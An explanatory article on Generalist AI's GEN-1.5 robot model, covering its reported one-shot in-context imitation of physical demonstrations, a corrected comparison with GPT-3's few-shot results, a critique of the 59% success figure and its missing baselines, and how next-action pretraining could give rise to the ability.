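# GEN-1.5's one-shot in-context imitation: how it arose from pretraining and what it implies for scaling robot models

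## What is one-shot in-context imitation, and what did Generalist report?

In one-shot in-context imitation, a person performs a new task once, the recording goes into the input of the model that controls the robot, and the robot then attempts the task with no training in between. In August 2026 the company Generalist AI reported that its newest model, GEN-1.5, can do this from demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds, on simple tasks such as twisting the lid off a jar, opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. Its average success rate over ten tasks was 59%.

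*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the post that announced the model, reports that GEN-1.5 can imitate a single demonstration even though Generalist AI did not train it to do so. Earlier robots had also learned from single demonstrations, but their makers had trained them for that purpose. Generalist AI's researchers discovered the ability while testing how little extra training a new task needed. They tried giving the robot none and found that it could still do some of the work. They call the reason "difficult to pinpoint".

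Generalist was founded in 2024. The Robot Report's *Generalist raises $400M to scale its general-purpose AI models* (2026) names its co-founders as Pete Florence (chief executive), Andy Zeng (chief scientist) and Andrew Barry (chief technology officer). According to Quartz (2026), Florence came from Google DeepMind, where he contributed to RT-2, an early robot model that drew on vision and language, and Barry came from the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) covers the June funding round. The Chinese outlet 智东西, in *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026), found about $198 million in further funding in a regulatory filing that August.

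Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes Generalist as having bet nearly everything on the idea that physical skill improves with scale, meaning more data, larger models and more computing power. Its earlier models, GEN-0 (November 2025) and GEN-1 (April 2026), followed the same approach. According to Li Yuan, Ted Xiao, a researcher who had worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, called learning a task from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and GEN-1.5 the best result so far towards it. Xiao compared the jump to using GPT-3 for the first time.

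### Two ways to teach a robot to put a marker into a cup

GEN-1.5 is a policy, a model that turns what a robot senses, such as camera images and its joint positions, into actions. Its weights, the many adjustable numbers in its neural network, determine how it responds to a given input. A policy can be written as π(a | o; θ), the probability of action a given observation o and weights θ.

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of someone doing a task competently. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, each moment of a recording pairs what the sensors registered with the action that followed. The network predicts an action from the sensor data, the training program measures how far that action is from the recorded one, and a gradient step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training consists of many gradient steps, each using one batch of data.

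Developers of large robot models run this process in two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns next-action prediction from broad data covering many activities. It receives the sensor readings up to some moment and predicts the movements that come next. In fine-tuning, developers run more gradient steps on data from the one task the robot will perform.

To fine-tune a robot model to put a marker into a cup, an example Generalist AI uses, someone records perhaps fifty demonstrations, moving the marker and cup between takes so that the policy doesn't depend on one layout. A computer then runs gradient steps on the recordings. Generalist AI says earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of steps for a new task. Its previous model, GEN-1, needed about an hour of robot data for each task it mastered. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and whatever the policy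 has learned about markers and cups is stored in that change.

The other way uses the context window, the recent input that the model can draw on at any one time. In GEN-1.5 it is 30 seconds long. For example, someone uses a pair of handheld grippers to drop one marker into a cup. Generalist calls the recording, which holds both sensor data and actions, a physical prompt. It might fill five of the 30 seconds, which leaves the rest for the robot's live observations. When the robot starts, its policy is π(a | o, d; θ), with the demonstration d as an added input and θ unchanged.

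Researchers call this in-context learning, a change in behavior that comes from examples in the input while the weights stay fixed. *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes it from fine-tuning, which writes new information into the weights, whereas in-context learning supplies it when the model chooses an action. The practical drawback, as Harvey (2026) points out in *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, is that what the robot learns this way does not persist. Once the recording is cleared from the context window, the robot can do no more than it could before seeing it, however well it did with the marker a minute earlier.

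This is remarkable because the robot has to adapt the demonstrated movement rather than repeat it. The marker will not be where it was in the demonstration, so a robot that replayed the recorded motion would close its gripper on bare table. The policy has to carry over what matters in the recording (the marker ends up in the cup) and ignore what doesn't (the marker started to the left of the cup). It also has to keep correcting its movements as the sensor readings change, which engineers call closed-loop control. A single demonstration also doesn't show whether it matters which hand does the work or whether the marker goes in tip first, so the policy can only fill such gaps with behavior learned in pretraining.

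### The comparison with GPT-3

The announcement's title echoes *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights. Generalist AI presents GEN-1.5 as a counterpart to GPT-3 for physical tasks.

Until then, the usual way to get strong results on a language task was to pretrain a model on a large body of text and fine-tune it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. Each new task needed a new dataset and another round of training. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the examples in the input. In the one-shot setting, the model received a description of the task and one worked example. In the few-shot setting, it received as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Generalist AI's post illustrates one-shot prompting with an input that pairs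 *Romeo and Juliet* with Shakespeare and then names *War and Peace*, which the model completes with Tolstoy. In the robot version, the worked example is a recording of a marker going into a cup.

On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score matched or beat those of the best fine-tuned models that also answered without looking anything up. Results on other tests were less consistent, and examples helped little on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference. Researchers took notice because the gain from examples tended to grow with model size, so an ability that had been weak in earlier systems looked likely to improve with scale. Anyone who could type a few examples could now give the same model a new task within a minute, and prompting became the ordinary way to use such models.

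The GPT-3 figures in Generalist AI's comparison need correcting. The company says GPT-3 reached roughly 45% average accuracy with one example, and up to about 65% with around 100, "across a broad suite of language tasks". Li Yuan repeats both figures as averages. They match GPT-3's results on a single puzzle in the paper by Brown and colleagues, in which the model has to recover a word that has a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters. GPT-3 solved 8.3% of these with no example, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. On the other four word puzzles in the set, its one-shot scores ranged from under 1% to about 26%. Brown and colleagues did average GPT-3's accuracy over 42 benchmarks, but in a separate chart, and they warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure. The company most likely took its figures from an early chart in the paper that plots only the punctuation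 puzzle.

So comparing GEN-1.5's 59% with GPT-3's 45% does not show that robots have overtaken the language models of 2020. It is still true that GPT-3 made learning from examples in the input work across far more tasks than its predecessors had.

The term "few-shot" also means different things in the two cases. GPT-3 received its hundred examples in the input, and its weights did not change. Generalist AI reports an average few-shot success rate of 83%, but only after ten gradient steps on about 50 demonstrations per task. In the older terminology this is fine-tuning, though a very small amount of it. The 50 demonstrations would not have fitted in the context window, because they total five minutes, or six seconds each, and the 30-second window can hold at most five, with no space left for live observations. Only the one-shot result is comparable to what GPT-3 did.

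### One-shot imitation before 2024

Generalist AI traces the ambition back to the 1954 patent behind Unimate, the first industrial robot, and to the Copy Demo that MIT built in 1970. An operator taught Unimate by guiding its arm through a motion, which the machine then repeated. This works on a production line, where every part arrives in the same place, but fails when a part arrives somewhere else. The Copy Demo used a camera to view a small structure of toy blocks, and a robot arm then built another like it. The system could adjust to what was in front of it, but it only worked with blocks.

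Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the problem its modern form and its name in *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017). They trained a network on pairs of demonstrations of the same task. The network received the whole first demonstration and a single moment from the second, and was trained to produce the action that followed that moment. Because the two demonstrations started from different layouts, the network could not copy the first one's movements and could reduce its error only by using that demonstration to identify the task. After training on enough pairs from enough tasks, the network could use one demonstration of an arrangement that was not in its training data to build that arrangement from a new starting position.

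It did this only with blocks. Duan and colleagues trained on 140 stacking tasks and tested on 43 others, each with between two and ten blocks. A hand-written program generated 1,000 runs for every training task, or 140,000 in all. The network received only the coordinates of each block relative to the gripper, not images. Success was close to perfect when a task took few moves and fell as the number of moves grew. The final arrangement of the blocks is enough to identify a stacking task, yet on the longer tasks a network that received the full demonstration did better than one that received only the final state. Duan and colleagues suspected that the order of the moves helped, because a finished tower does not show which block to pick up first.

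Their group soon took the method out of simulation. OpenAI's *Robots that learn* describes a physical arm that stacked blocks after a person had performed the task once in virtual reality, with all training done on simulated scenes. Other researchers worked on reducing the reliance on coordinates. *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (2017) went straight from camera pixels to actions and included trials on real robots. Meta-learning trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. An inner loop briefly adapts the model to one task, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights across many tasks so that this adaptation works better. Here the single demonstration was used to compute a gradient update, so the method was one-shot but not in-context. Huang and colleagues stress this distinction, since "one-shot" refers only to the number of demonstrations and not to whether the weights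 change.

These systems were limited by the range of tasks they trained on, and better cameras or larger networks alone would not have removed that limit. As Huang and colleagues observe, a policy that learns to use demonstrations from a family of tasks learns the distinctions that matter within that family. A network trained on block arrangements learns to extract a block arrangement from a recording, but there is no reason to expect it to do anything sensible with a recording of somebody opening a zip. Duan and colleagues expected that a much greater variety of training tasks would make their method general. But each new task needed its own matched demonstrations, and for physical work outside a simulator people have to produce those by hand. Generalist AI says that in the decades before GEN-1.5, in-context learning appeared in many forms, including in its own team's earlier work, but always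 within a narrow set of variations or with restrictions on the objects, the type of task or the sensors.

GEN-1.5 appears to have avoided much of that narrowness without the matched pairs or the two loops of meta-learning. How did the model learn to follow demonstrations when nobody had made that a training goal? And if large-scale pretraining produced the ability, how much would further pretraining improve it?

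## How does GEN-1.5 act on a demonstration, and how often does it succeed?

*Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки* (Фокин, 2026) describes the robot in Generalist AI's tests as a stationary, two-armed machine that works on objects on a table.

### From a recording to a moving robot

A person can record the demonstration with a pair of handheld grippers. Li Yuan compares the devices Generalist uses to collect data to a robot's hand with a camera on it, which a person holds while doing ordinary work. Someone who unzips a pencil pouch this way has to use gripper jaws instead of fingers, so the recording contains movements that the robot's own grippers could make. The operator can also use a recording of the robot doing the task.

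In Generalist AI's drag-and-drop interface, the operator picks a recording and drops it into the context window. The recording takes up 3 to 12 seconds of the 30-second window. The robot's live observations fill the rest, and the oldest observations drop out as new ones arrive. GEN-1.5 also accepts instructions in words. Generalist AI says the model has to infer the goal from the demonstration, which suggests that the testers gave no such instructions, although the company does not say so outright.

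GEN-1.5 uses the contents of the window to compute action trajectories, which are planned movements with 100 points per second (100 Hz), so a 12-second attempt has 1,200 points. The company describes the control as closed-loop but doesn't state how often the model replaces a trajectory with a new one.

The longer the prompt, the less of its own recent past the robot can draw on. A 3-second demonstration leaves 27 seconds for live observations, and a 12-second one leaves 18. Two demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds each leave between 6 and 24 seconds.

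This is ample for a single short task: even with the longest prompt, an attempt can last 1.5 times as long as the demonstration before its first moments drop out of the window. With two long prompts, the window has room for only the last six seconds of the robot's own activity, while doing both tasks at the demonstrator's pace would take 24 seconds. Soon after starting the second task, the robot would have no record of how it had done the first. That matters little if it can see the result of the first task, such as an open zip. But Huang and colleagues point out that long procedures get difficult when a finished step looks the same as an unfinished one. For instance, a robot that has to add one spoonful of salt to a pot can't tell by looking at the pot whether it has already done so.

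The input switches abruptly from the recording to the live observations. In one frame the demonstrator's pouch is open, and in the next the robot's pouch is closed and in a different place. According to Generalist AI, the model was never trained on such jumps in time, which makes it more surprising that the procedure works.

The company has not published an analysis of how GEN-1.5 uses a demonstration from moment to moment. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) studied this in a policy they had trained to follow demonstrations. As the robot worked, that policy drew most heavily on the part of the demonstration that matched the robot's current progress. GEN-1.5 may work similarly, but no published evidence shows whether it does.

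### Chained, simulated and bare-handed prompts

Generalist AI also shows three variations on this procedure. It supports them with videos and gives no success rate for any of them.

One variation puts two demonstrations into the window together. In Generalist AI's example, one recording shows someone unzipping a pencil pouch and the other, made separately, shows someone taking money out of it, with no transition between them. The robot opened the pouch and then took out the money. In between, it repositioned its arms, changed its grip and recovered from errors, using movements that appear in neither recording. Generalist AI suggests that users could keep a small library of short prompts and combine them for longer jobs, which it calls physical prompt engineering. The 30-second window tightly limits this for now, since three 12-second prompts would not fit.

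The pouch is also a favorable example because it has to be open before the robot can take money out. A model that ignored the order of the prompts would still do the two tasks in the right order. A better test would use two tasks that can be done in either order, such as stacking two cups and opening a book. If the robot swapped the tasks whenever the operator swapped the recordings, it would have to be getting the order from the prompts.

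Another variation uses a demonstration from a simulator. A scripted program, a trained software agent or a person steering a simulated robot can produce the recording, and the physical robot then does the task on a real table. GEN-1.5's pretraining included no simulated images or physics, so the recording looks unlike anything in its training data. Roboticists use "zero-shot sim-to-real transfer" to mean training a policy on a task in a simulator and then running it in the real world, but GEN-1.5 had not trained on the task in either place. Generalist AI reports that the prompted behavior carries over to different hands and to objects of other sizes in other positions. If transfer from simulation proved reliable, people could produce many prompts by script without touching a gripper. So far the company claims it only for "a subset of tasks" and doesn't say how large the subset is.

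In the last variation, a person does the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot reproduces it right afterwards. This is harder than copying a recording made with handheld grippers, which includes the gripper's movements. A bare-handed demonstration provides only images of fingers, which the robot does not have. Researchers call this mismatch an embodiment gap. In the drawing experiments by Patel and colleagues, removing the actions from a demonstration and keeping only the images made the policy worse at copying new figures, so a lower success rate with bare hands would not be surprising. Generalist AI says the transfer works "in some cases", and Harvey also writes that the model can copy some human-hand demonstrations, but neither reports how many attempts failed.

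The videos show that each of these behaviors happened at least once, which is worth knowing because the company did not train for them. But a user deciding whether to rely on a simulated prompt would need to know how often it works.

### Ten tasks and an average of 59%

Only the basic procedure, with one demonstration in the window, comes with a success rate. IoT Tech News (2026) lists the ten tasks behind it:

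- taking money out of a purse
- twisting the lid off a glass jar
- folding paper
- stacking two cups
- sweeping up trash with a brush
- opening the cover of a book
- brushing a cube into a bowl
- turning a phone upside down
- unzipping a pencil pouch
- removing a vacuum pad

The robot succeeded at these tasks 59% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Generalist AI calls the tasks simple and the success rates modest. Each task is a single short action or close to it, and two of the ten involve sweeping something with a brush. Li Yuan notes that nobody outside the company yet knows how well physical prompting works on long tasks, complicated soft objects or entirely unfamiliar scenes. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, a Generalist investor, is cautiously optimistic. According to Li Yuan, he also warned that success from one demonstration depends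 on how much the new task differs from the pretraining data.

A robot that fails two times in five is too unreliable for a production line, and chaining tasks would lower its success rate further. If each task succeeds 59% of the time and failures are independent, the robot completes two tasks in a row in about 35% of attempts and three in about 21%. Physical prompting could already help get a robot started on a task that engineers then refine, which is how Generalist AI presents it. The same model averaged 83% after a small amount of fine-tuning. In some cases, though, a demonstration in the context window did better than one to five gradient steps on the same data.

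Generalist AI says prompted skills are also more likely than fine-tuned ones to fail when conditions change. The company adds that they can withstand some disturbances and that the robot can recover from some mistakes. It gives no numbers for either statement. The widely shared scenes of a robot sweeping with a banana or scooping up a block with a dustpan came from a fine-tuned model, so they don't show how robust prompted skills are.

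It is also unclear what counted as a success, because the text of the company's post contains no scoring rules or time limits. A zip left three quarters open or a sheet of paper folded crookedly could count as a success or a failure, and the robot might get ten seconds for a task or a minute. These choices could change the average considerably.

### What the ten-point spread can and cannot mean

Generalist AI reports a success rate of "59% (±10% std. dev.)" but doesn't explain in the text what the deviation covers. It most naturally reads as the standard deviation of the success rates for the ten tasks. Most tasks would then have success rates between 49% and 69%, which would suggest that the ability is fairly even across different kinds of work.

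Whether it is such evidence depends on the number of trials, which the text does not give either. Suppose that all ten tasks were equally hard and that every attempt had the same probability p of success. The measured rates would still differ from task to task by luck. For n attempts per task, the standard deviation of a measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.59, p(1 − p) is about 0.242, so the standard deviation is 0.10 when n is 0.242 / 0.01, or about 24. With 24 trials per task, chance alone would produce all of the reported spread, and the spread would give no information about how the tasks differ.

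Real differences between tasks add to the spread that chance produces (strictly, the variances add, and a variance is the square of a standard deviation). The number of trials therefore determines how much room a total of 10 points leaves for real differences:

| Trials per task | Spread from chance alone | Real spread between tasks that fits a total of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.6 points | none, since chance already exceeds the total |
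| 24 | 10.0 points | none |
| 50 | 7.0 points | about 7 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | about 9 points |

The deviation in the top row is oddly small. With ten trials per task, a common number in robotics because each trial takes a person's time, the ten rates should have scattered by 15 points or more. Even if the tasks were equally difficult, a scatter as small as 10 points would occur less than one time in ten, and folding paper is unlikely to be exactly as difficult as pulling off a vacuum pad. So either Generalist AI ran many more than 24 trials per task, or the ten rates were unusually close together by chance, or the deviation measures something else.

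The figure might, for example, describe how much the overall average changed when the company repeated the whole test. Success rates on individual tasks could then range from 20% to 95% without the figure showing it. It can't be the standard deviation of single attempts, each scored as a success or a failure, because at a 59% success rate that is always about 49 points.

The "±10" is most naturally read as the standard deviation across the ten tasks, in which case the average is more precise than "±10" suggests. Dividing 10 points by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 3.2 points, and a conventional 95% interval for the average of about 52% to 66%. This calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of all the short tabletop tasks the company could have tried, but Generalist AI chose them and does not explain how.

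The choice of recordings could also affect the 59% figure. An operator with a drag-and-drop library can try several demonstrations of the same task and keep the one that works best. If the testers did this before they started counting, 59% would overstate what a newcomer gets from a first recording, but it might understate what a practiced user could get if the testers used one arbitrary recording per task. Demonstration quality does affect performance in other systems. When Patel and colleagues inserted three pauses into each of their drawing demonstrations, the policy's error rose by 24%.

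### Runs with no demonstration, or with the wrong one

The lack of any comparison is a bigger gap than the trial count. The post's text does not give a success rate for the same robot at the same table without a demonstration in its context window.

The published average of 59% doesn't show how much the demonstration helps, because GEN-1.5 might sometimes succeed without one. For example, it has trained on many recordings of people handling things, and people usually open a closed pencil pouch, so the model might start on the zip unprompted. If it would have succeeded in half of such attempts anyway, the demonstration adds nine percentage points, but if it would have succeeded in only one in twenty, the demonstration adds 54.

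Huang and colleagues cite a result from NOLO, a robot navigation system that can receive a video of a simulated building before finding its way around it. NOLO reached its goal in 43.65% of runs with the video and 33.58% without. From the first figure alone, readers might credit the video with the whole result, but the system did more than three quarters as well without it.

This objection probably applies more to some of the ten tasks than to others. A jar with a lid on it suggests an action almost as strongly as a closed pouch does. A phone lying on a table does not particularly suggest turning it upside down, and it would be strange for a robot to do so unprompted 59% of the time. The pretrained model therefore seems unlikely to get anywhere near 59% across all ten tasks without a demonstration in its context window. Until somebody runs that test, we can only guess how far below 59% it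 would fall.

Running the robot with the wrong demonstration would test whether it takes the task from the demonstration or from the scene. Huang and colleagues recommend comparing the correct demonstration with none and with one that shows another feasible behavior in the same scene. With a brush, a cube and a bowl on the table, the operator could show the cube going into the bowl in one recording and off to the left in another. If the robot did what each recording showed, the task information would have to come from the recording, but if it swept the cube into the bowl both times, the scene would be determining its behavior. Robot models that take written instructions often fail this kind of test. On LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that pairs familiar layouts with instructions for a different but feasible task, many of them still did the task that usually went with the layout.

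Testing the model with an unrelated demonstration would also be informative. With an empty context window, a pretrained model may make the robot pause or move aimlessly, because it has no earlier activity to continue. Almost any recording of purposeful work might get it started, and it could then infer the task from the objects on the table. If a video of someone stacking cups made the robot better at unzipping pouches, part of the benefit of a prompt would be unrelated to the task it shows.

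Patel and colleagues trained a policy on three ways of folding a sweater. Each started from the same fully unfolded sweater, so only the demonstration indicated which fold to make. In 25 attempts at each, the robot made the right-sleeve fold every time, the left-sleeve fold 19 times and the bottom-up fold 15 times. In 12 of the 16 failures, it carried out some or all of a different fold, often quite competently. In the other four, it chose the correct fold but dropped the sleeve. A comparison policy that received the task in words instead of a demonstration failed only once in 75 attempts.

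Patel and colleagues attribute the confusion to the policy having learned only three tasks, so there is no reason to expect GEN-1.5 to mix up tasks at the same rate. But the experiment shows that a success rate alone doesn't distinguish fumbles from competent performances of the wrong task. GEN-1.5 fails in 41% of its attempts, and Generalist AI does not report how many of those failures were of each kind. A robot that fumbles needs better motor skill, while one that does the wrong task needs to make better use of the demonstration. For this reason, Huang and colleagues advise researchers to score the choice of task and its physical completion separately.

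Two further comparisons would be easy to add. One is to replay the recorded movements without the model. A replay should fail once the objects have moved, and Li Yuan reports that they did move between the demonstration and the attempt, but neither Li Yuan nor the company says how far. If the jar moved only a centimeter or two, a replay might still work fairly well. The other comparison is to describe the task in words, since GEN-1.5 accepts language. Generalist AI argues that many actions are easier to show than to describe, such as seating one Lego brick exactly on another. That is plausible for Lego, but "unzip the pouch" and "stack the two cups" are complete instructions. If the model did equally well with those few words, the demonstrations in this test would be doing little more than identifying the task.

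Running 24 trials of each of the ten tasks would mean 240 attempts per condition. If each attempt lasted 12 seconds, a condition would take only 48 minutes of robot movement, plus the time a person needs to put everything back on the table. At that sample size, a 10-point difference between two conditions' average success rates would be a little over twice its standard error, which is enough to notice.

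Currently, only Generalist AI can run these tests. Two days after the announcement, Li Yuan noted that every core number came from the company, which had not published a paper, the model's weights or enough training detail for anyone to reproduce GEN-1.5. No outside group has published a replication since. With the weights alone, outsiders could measure how much a demonstration changes the robot's behavior, but they could not tell whether the tasks were new to the model, because that depends on what was in the pretraining data, as Huang and colleagues point out.

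## How was GEN-1.5 trained, and in what sense was the ability not trained for?

GEN-1.5 learned by predicting the next movements in recordings of physical activity. Generalist AI says nobody designed any part of this training to teach the model to follow demonstrations. The published details are consistent with this, but they also show that ordinary next-action prediction can reward that ability even if nobody intends it to.

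### Eight months of next-action prediction

Generalist AI started pretraining GEN-1.5 at about the same time as GEN-1. The run had lasted more than eight months when the company announced GEN-1.5 in August 2026, so it must have begun by December 2025. The training recordings came from homes, warehouses, factories and other places.

During training, a program picks continuous stretches of these recordings at random, regardless of where one task ends and another begins. A stretch might start halfway through folding a shirt and stop as the person reaches for the next one.

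The company tracked progress by measuring prediction error on recordings it had kept out of training. This error kept falling across three training phases, although the company doesn't say what separates the phases. The error measures how closely the model's predictions match what someone did in a recording, so it doesn't directly show whether a robot can finish a task.

Generalist AI says it kept the run going because every metric it tracked kept improving. During the run, its engineers made "successive surgical architectural and algorithmic changes", some of which brought sudden gains. The word "surgical" suggests that they altered a partly trained network and continued training it instead of starting again. If so, GEN-1.5 came from a changing recipe as well as a longer run, and an ability that appeared late in the eight months could be due to the extra data, one of the changes, or both.

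### What the company has not published

Li Yuan notes that Generalist AI has not released GEN-1.5's exact size, the total amount of training data, the share of weights trained from scratch or a full training recipe. For GEN-1, the company disclosed more than 500,000 hours of data, and GEN-1.5 probably used more. The company also said that it had trained about 99% of GEN-1's weights from scratch, rather than starting from a model already trained on web text and images.

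Li Yuan also reports that, by the company's figure, the training system can read the equivalent of 6.85 years of human activity per day, or about 60,000 hours. At that rate, it would read 500,000 hours in a little over eight days and could read them all nearly 30 times in eight months. It is unknown whether the GEN-1.5 run was that fast, but the model could well have been trained on the same recordings many times. If so, the same action would have appeared with different amounts of history before it, because the program cuts its stretches at random.

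Little is known about the architecture either. According to Li Yuan, Generalist AI resists both of the usual labels for such systems, "vision-language-action model" and "world model". The first usually means a model that links seeing, understanding language and acting. The second usually means one that predicts how an action will change the surroundings and plans accordingly. The company has not described a separate part of GEN-1.5 that predicts the future.

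The most important omission for explaining in-context learning is the mix of tasks in the training data. Thirty seconds on a packing line may show the same job several times, while someone tidying a kitchen may not repeat a job in that time. The company doesn't say how much of its data is of either kind, or how heavily it edited the recordings. It searched 1,891,392 scenes by text description for precedents for the robot's behavior, so it has descriptions of a large part of its data, but it doesn't say whether the model saw any of these descriptions in training.

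### From hundreds of gradient steps to none

The discovery came from fine-tuning tests that the team ran while pretraining continued. The team first needed hundreds of gradient steps to teach the model a new task, then tens, and eventually a single step on one minute of data. After that one step, the robot succeeded 66.5% of the time on a task held out for testing, and larger batches and higher learning rates (which make each step change the weights more) improved that result. The team then put a demonstration in the context window and took no gradient steps.

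Li Yuan presents zero as the last term in this falling series, and IoT Tech News also says the number of steps needed fell as training progressed. But the drop to zero differs in kind from the earlier drops, because the model no longer gets information about the task through changes to its weights. The team had to supply the demonstration in the input instead, and a model that adapts quickly through its weights won't necessarily be able to use a demonstration in its input.

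It is also unclear how far the series measures the model's improvement. The team tested fewer and fewer steps as the model improved, and the company doesn't say whether it went back and tried one step, or none, on earlier versions. An early version might already have been able to follow demonstrations without anyone having checked. If the company saved copies of the model during the run, as developers normally do, it could give each copy the same prompts. This would show when the ability appeared and whether it came gradually or all at once, but the company has published no such test.

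Generalist AI said that nobody had seen a robot model learn in so few gradient steps before. IoT Tech News instead reports this as a claim about learning purely from context, which earlier robots had already shown within narrower limits.

### What the company rules out

Generalist AI says that it "did not explicitly train for" the new capabilities. It backs this up by naming several methods that it did not use:

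- It made no architectural changes to promote in-context learning. Duan and colleagues, by contrast, built their 2017 network with a separate part for processing the demonstration.
- It used no meta-learning loop to make the model adapt well from little data.
- It added no auxiliary objectives to encourage improvisation. An auxiliary objective is an extra term in the loss, the error that training tries to reduce.
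- It had no special system for packing examples into the context window, so the model did not train on inputs assembled from separate recordings of a task.

These denials are more useful than a general statement that the ability "emerged" because they are specific, but they are also limited. The company rules out auxiliary objectives that encourage improvisation, but not others, such as predicting future camera images. None of the architectural changes was meant to produce in-context learning, but one of them may still have helped to do so.

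Generalist AI says only that it didn't design the training to produce the ability. The technology site tbreak shortened the claim to "The capabilities were not trained for", omitting the word "explicitly", which makes it easy to misread as saying that nothing in the training encouraged the ability.

### Why ordinary training can still reward the ability

GEN-1.5 needs its 30-second memory to use a physical prompt. The company does not say why it chose that length, or whether the memory was that long from the start. Memory also has everyday uses for a robot, such as keeping track of an object that its own arm is hiding.

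The training objective also gives the model a reason to use that memory. Generalist AI has not published its loss function, but in general form, next-action prediction minimizes the average of

ℓ(Aₜ; hₜ),

where hₜ is the recent history up to time t, including the current observation, Aₜ is the set of actions that came next in the recording, and ℓ is the prediction error. The formula doesn't mention demonstrations, but any part of the history that improves the prediction lowers the loss.

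Suppose two workers in identical warehouses sort red and blue blocks into two closed boxes. One puts red blocks in the left box and blue blocks in the right, and the other does the reverse. Both work equally often. When one of them picks up a red block, the camera image doesn't show which box it will go into. A model that uses only this image will be right half the time, but it can be right every time if it also uses the previous ten seconds, in which another red block went into the left box. The earlier block serves as a demonstration for the later one, even though nobody labeled it as one.

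This incentive can be measured with information theory. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the recorded action, memory can reduce the average loss by at most the conditional mutual information I(Aₜ; hₜ | oₜ), which is how much the history hₜ adds to what the current observation oₜ already reveals about the next action. In the example, this is one bit per block. If the boxes were transparent and each already held blocks of one color, the image alone would determine the action, and memory would not reduce the loss at all. Huang and colleagues likewise note that if the current scene always determines the action, a model can fit its training data well without learning to use earlier input.

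Whether the model learns to follow demonstrations therefore depends on how often the next action in a recording is ambiguous without the earlier seconds. Even then, the model may learn simpler uses for its memory. GEN-1.5 plans 100 points per second, and a hand's position barely changes in a hundredth of a second, so continuing the last movement is often a good prediction. As Huang and colleagues point out, relying on previous actions can improve a policy's fit to recordings while making it worse at controlling a robot. A policy may also use the history to recognize the habits of whoever made the recording. Both shortcuts lower the loss without requiring the policy to work out what task someone is doing. A model trained on next-action prediction can therefore learn to follow demonstrations, but isn't guaranteed to.

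### Continuous recordings versus matched demonstrations

Huang and colleagues distinguish training on continuous streams, as in GEN-1.5, from training on paired episodes, the method that Duan and colleagues used for block stacking. In paired training, the input also includes a demonstration D from a separate recording of the same task, so the error becomes

ℓ(Aₜ; hₜ, D),

where Aₜ and hₜ come from the recording whose actions the model has to predict.

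The clearest large-scale example is the robot model described in Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, which came out in the same month as GEN-1.5. Skild AI built the model from the start to learn in context. In its pretraining data, only a demonstration specifies the task. The demonstration may come from a different scene, camera angle or body, so the model has to infer what the demonstrator was trying to do, which objects correspond to which, and how far the task has progressed. Skild AI has published only this outline so far and promises training details in later posts.

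| | GEN-1.5 (stream training) | S1 (paired training) |
|---|---|---|
| What comes before the actions to be predicted | Earlier seconds of the same recording | A demonstration of the task |
| What links the two | They follow each other in time | Developers matched them by task |
| Change of scene between them | None, beyond what happens in the recording | Often, including changes of viewpoint or body |
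| Use of a demonstration on a new task | A departure from the training format | The same format as in training |

The difference lies in how developers arrange the training data. Huang and colleagues cite ICRT, a policy whose input begins with a demonstration, including its actions, and continues with the robot's own attempt. A model trained on continuous recordings can use the same kind of network and the same loss function, but the earlier part of its input comes from the same recording instead of a separate demonstration.

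Pairing also gives developers some control over what the model takes from a demonstration. Huang and colleagues observe that if developers match every recording labeled "put the object away", the model may learn to copy the destination and ignore how the demonstrator gripped the object. Matching only recordings with the same grip would teach it that the grip matters. GEN-1.5's developers made no such choices. Its training rewarded attention to whatever in the previous seconds helped predict the next ones, whether that was the goal, the grip or the speed of the work. The company therefore can't tell from the training design which features of a demonstration the model will copy, and has to find out by testing.

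Stream training can also include pairs that arise by accident. If a worker closes two identical boxes within 30 seconds, the recording contains two instances of one task, and the first can help the model predict the second. Generalist AI did not build these pairs, but it may have collected a great many of them. They would be easier than Skild AI's pairs, because the same person would usually be working in the same place with similar objects.

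Skild AI describes its pretraining as the outer loop of meta-learning and says the demonstration drives an inner loop that leaves the weights unchanged. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3, which was trained on ordinary text, in similar terms. GEN-1.5 might also have gone through a meta-learning loop in that broad sense. This is compatible with Generalist AI's denial, which concerns a loop that engineers build on purpose.

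### Not intended, not predicted, not understood

People who call the ability unplanned or mysterious can mean quite different things, and the evidence for each is different.

Generalist AI is the only source for the claim that it did not intend this ability. The company says it "did not set out to specifically build a one-shot learner", and the training method it describes is consistent with this. Huang and colleagues repeat the description in their survey, but they take it from the company, so it isn't independent confirmation, which would require the training code and data.

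The company did want something close to this ability. Its stated goal is a robot that people can walk up to and put to work on any task almost immediately, and it was tracking how much data and computing each new task required. The company doesn't say how it chose which changes to keep, but if its engineers kept those that made fine-tuning faster, they were selecting for a model that adapts easily, even though the loss had no term for this. Such selection would not have targeted learning from demonstrations in the context window, which the team had not yet tried, but it might have favored some of the same underlying skills.

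Generalist AI also calls it "unexpected" that a demonstration in the input "yields any measurable competence at all" without training for it. The team still thought the test worth running because GPT-3 had shown six years earlier that a model trained only to continue sequences could learn from examples in its input, and every trend the company measured pointed towards easier adaptation. But nobody had forecast when a robot model would learn this way, or how well it would work.

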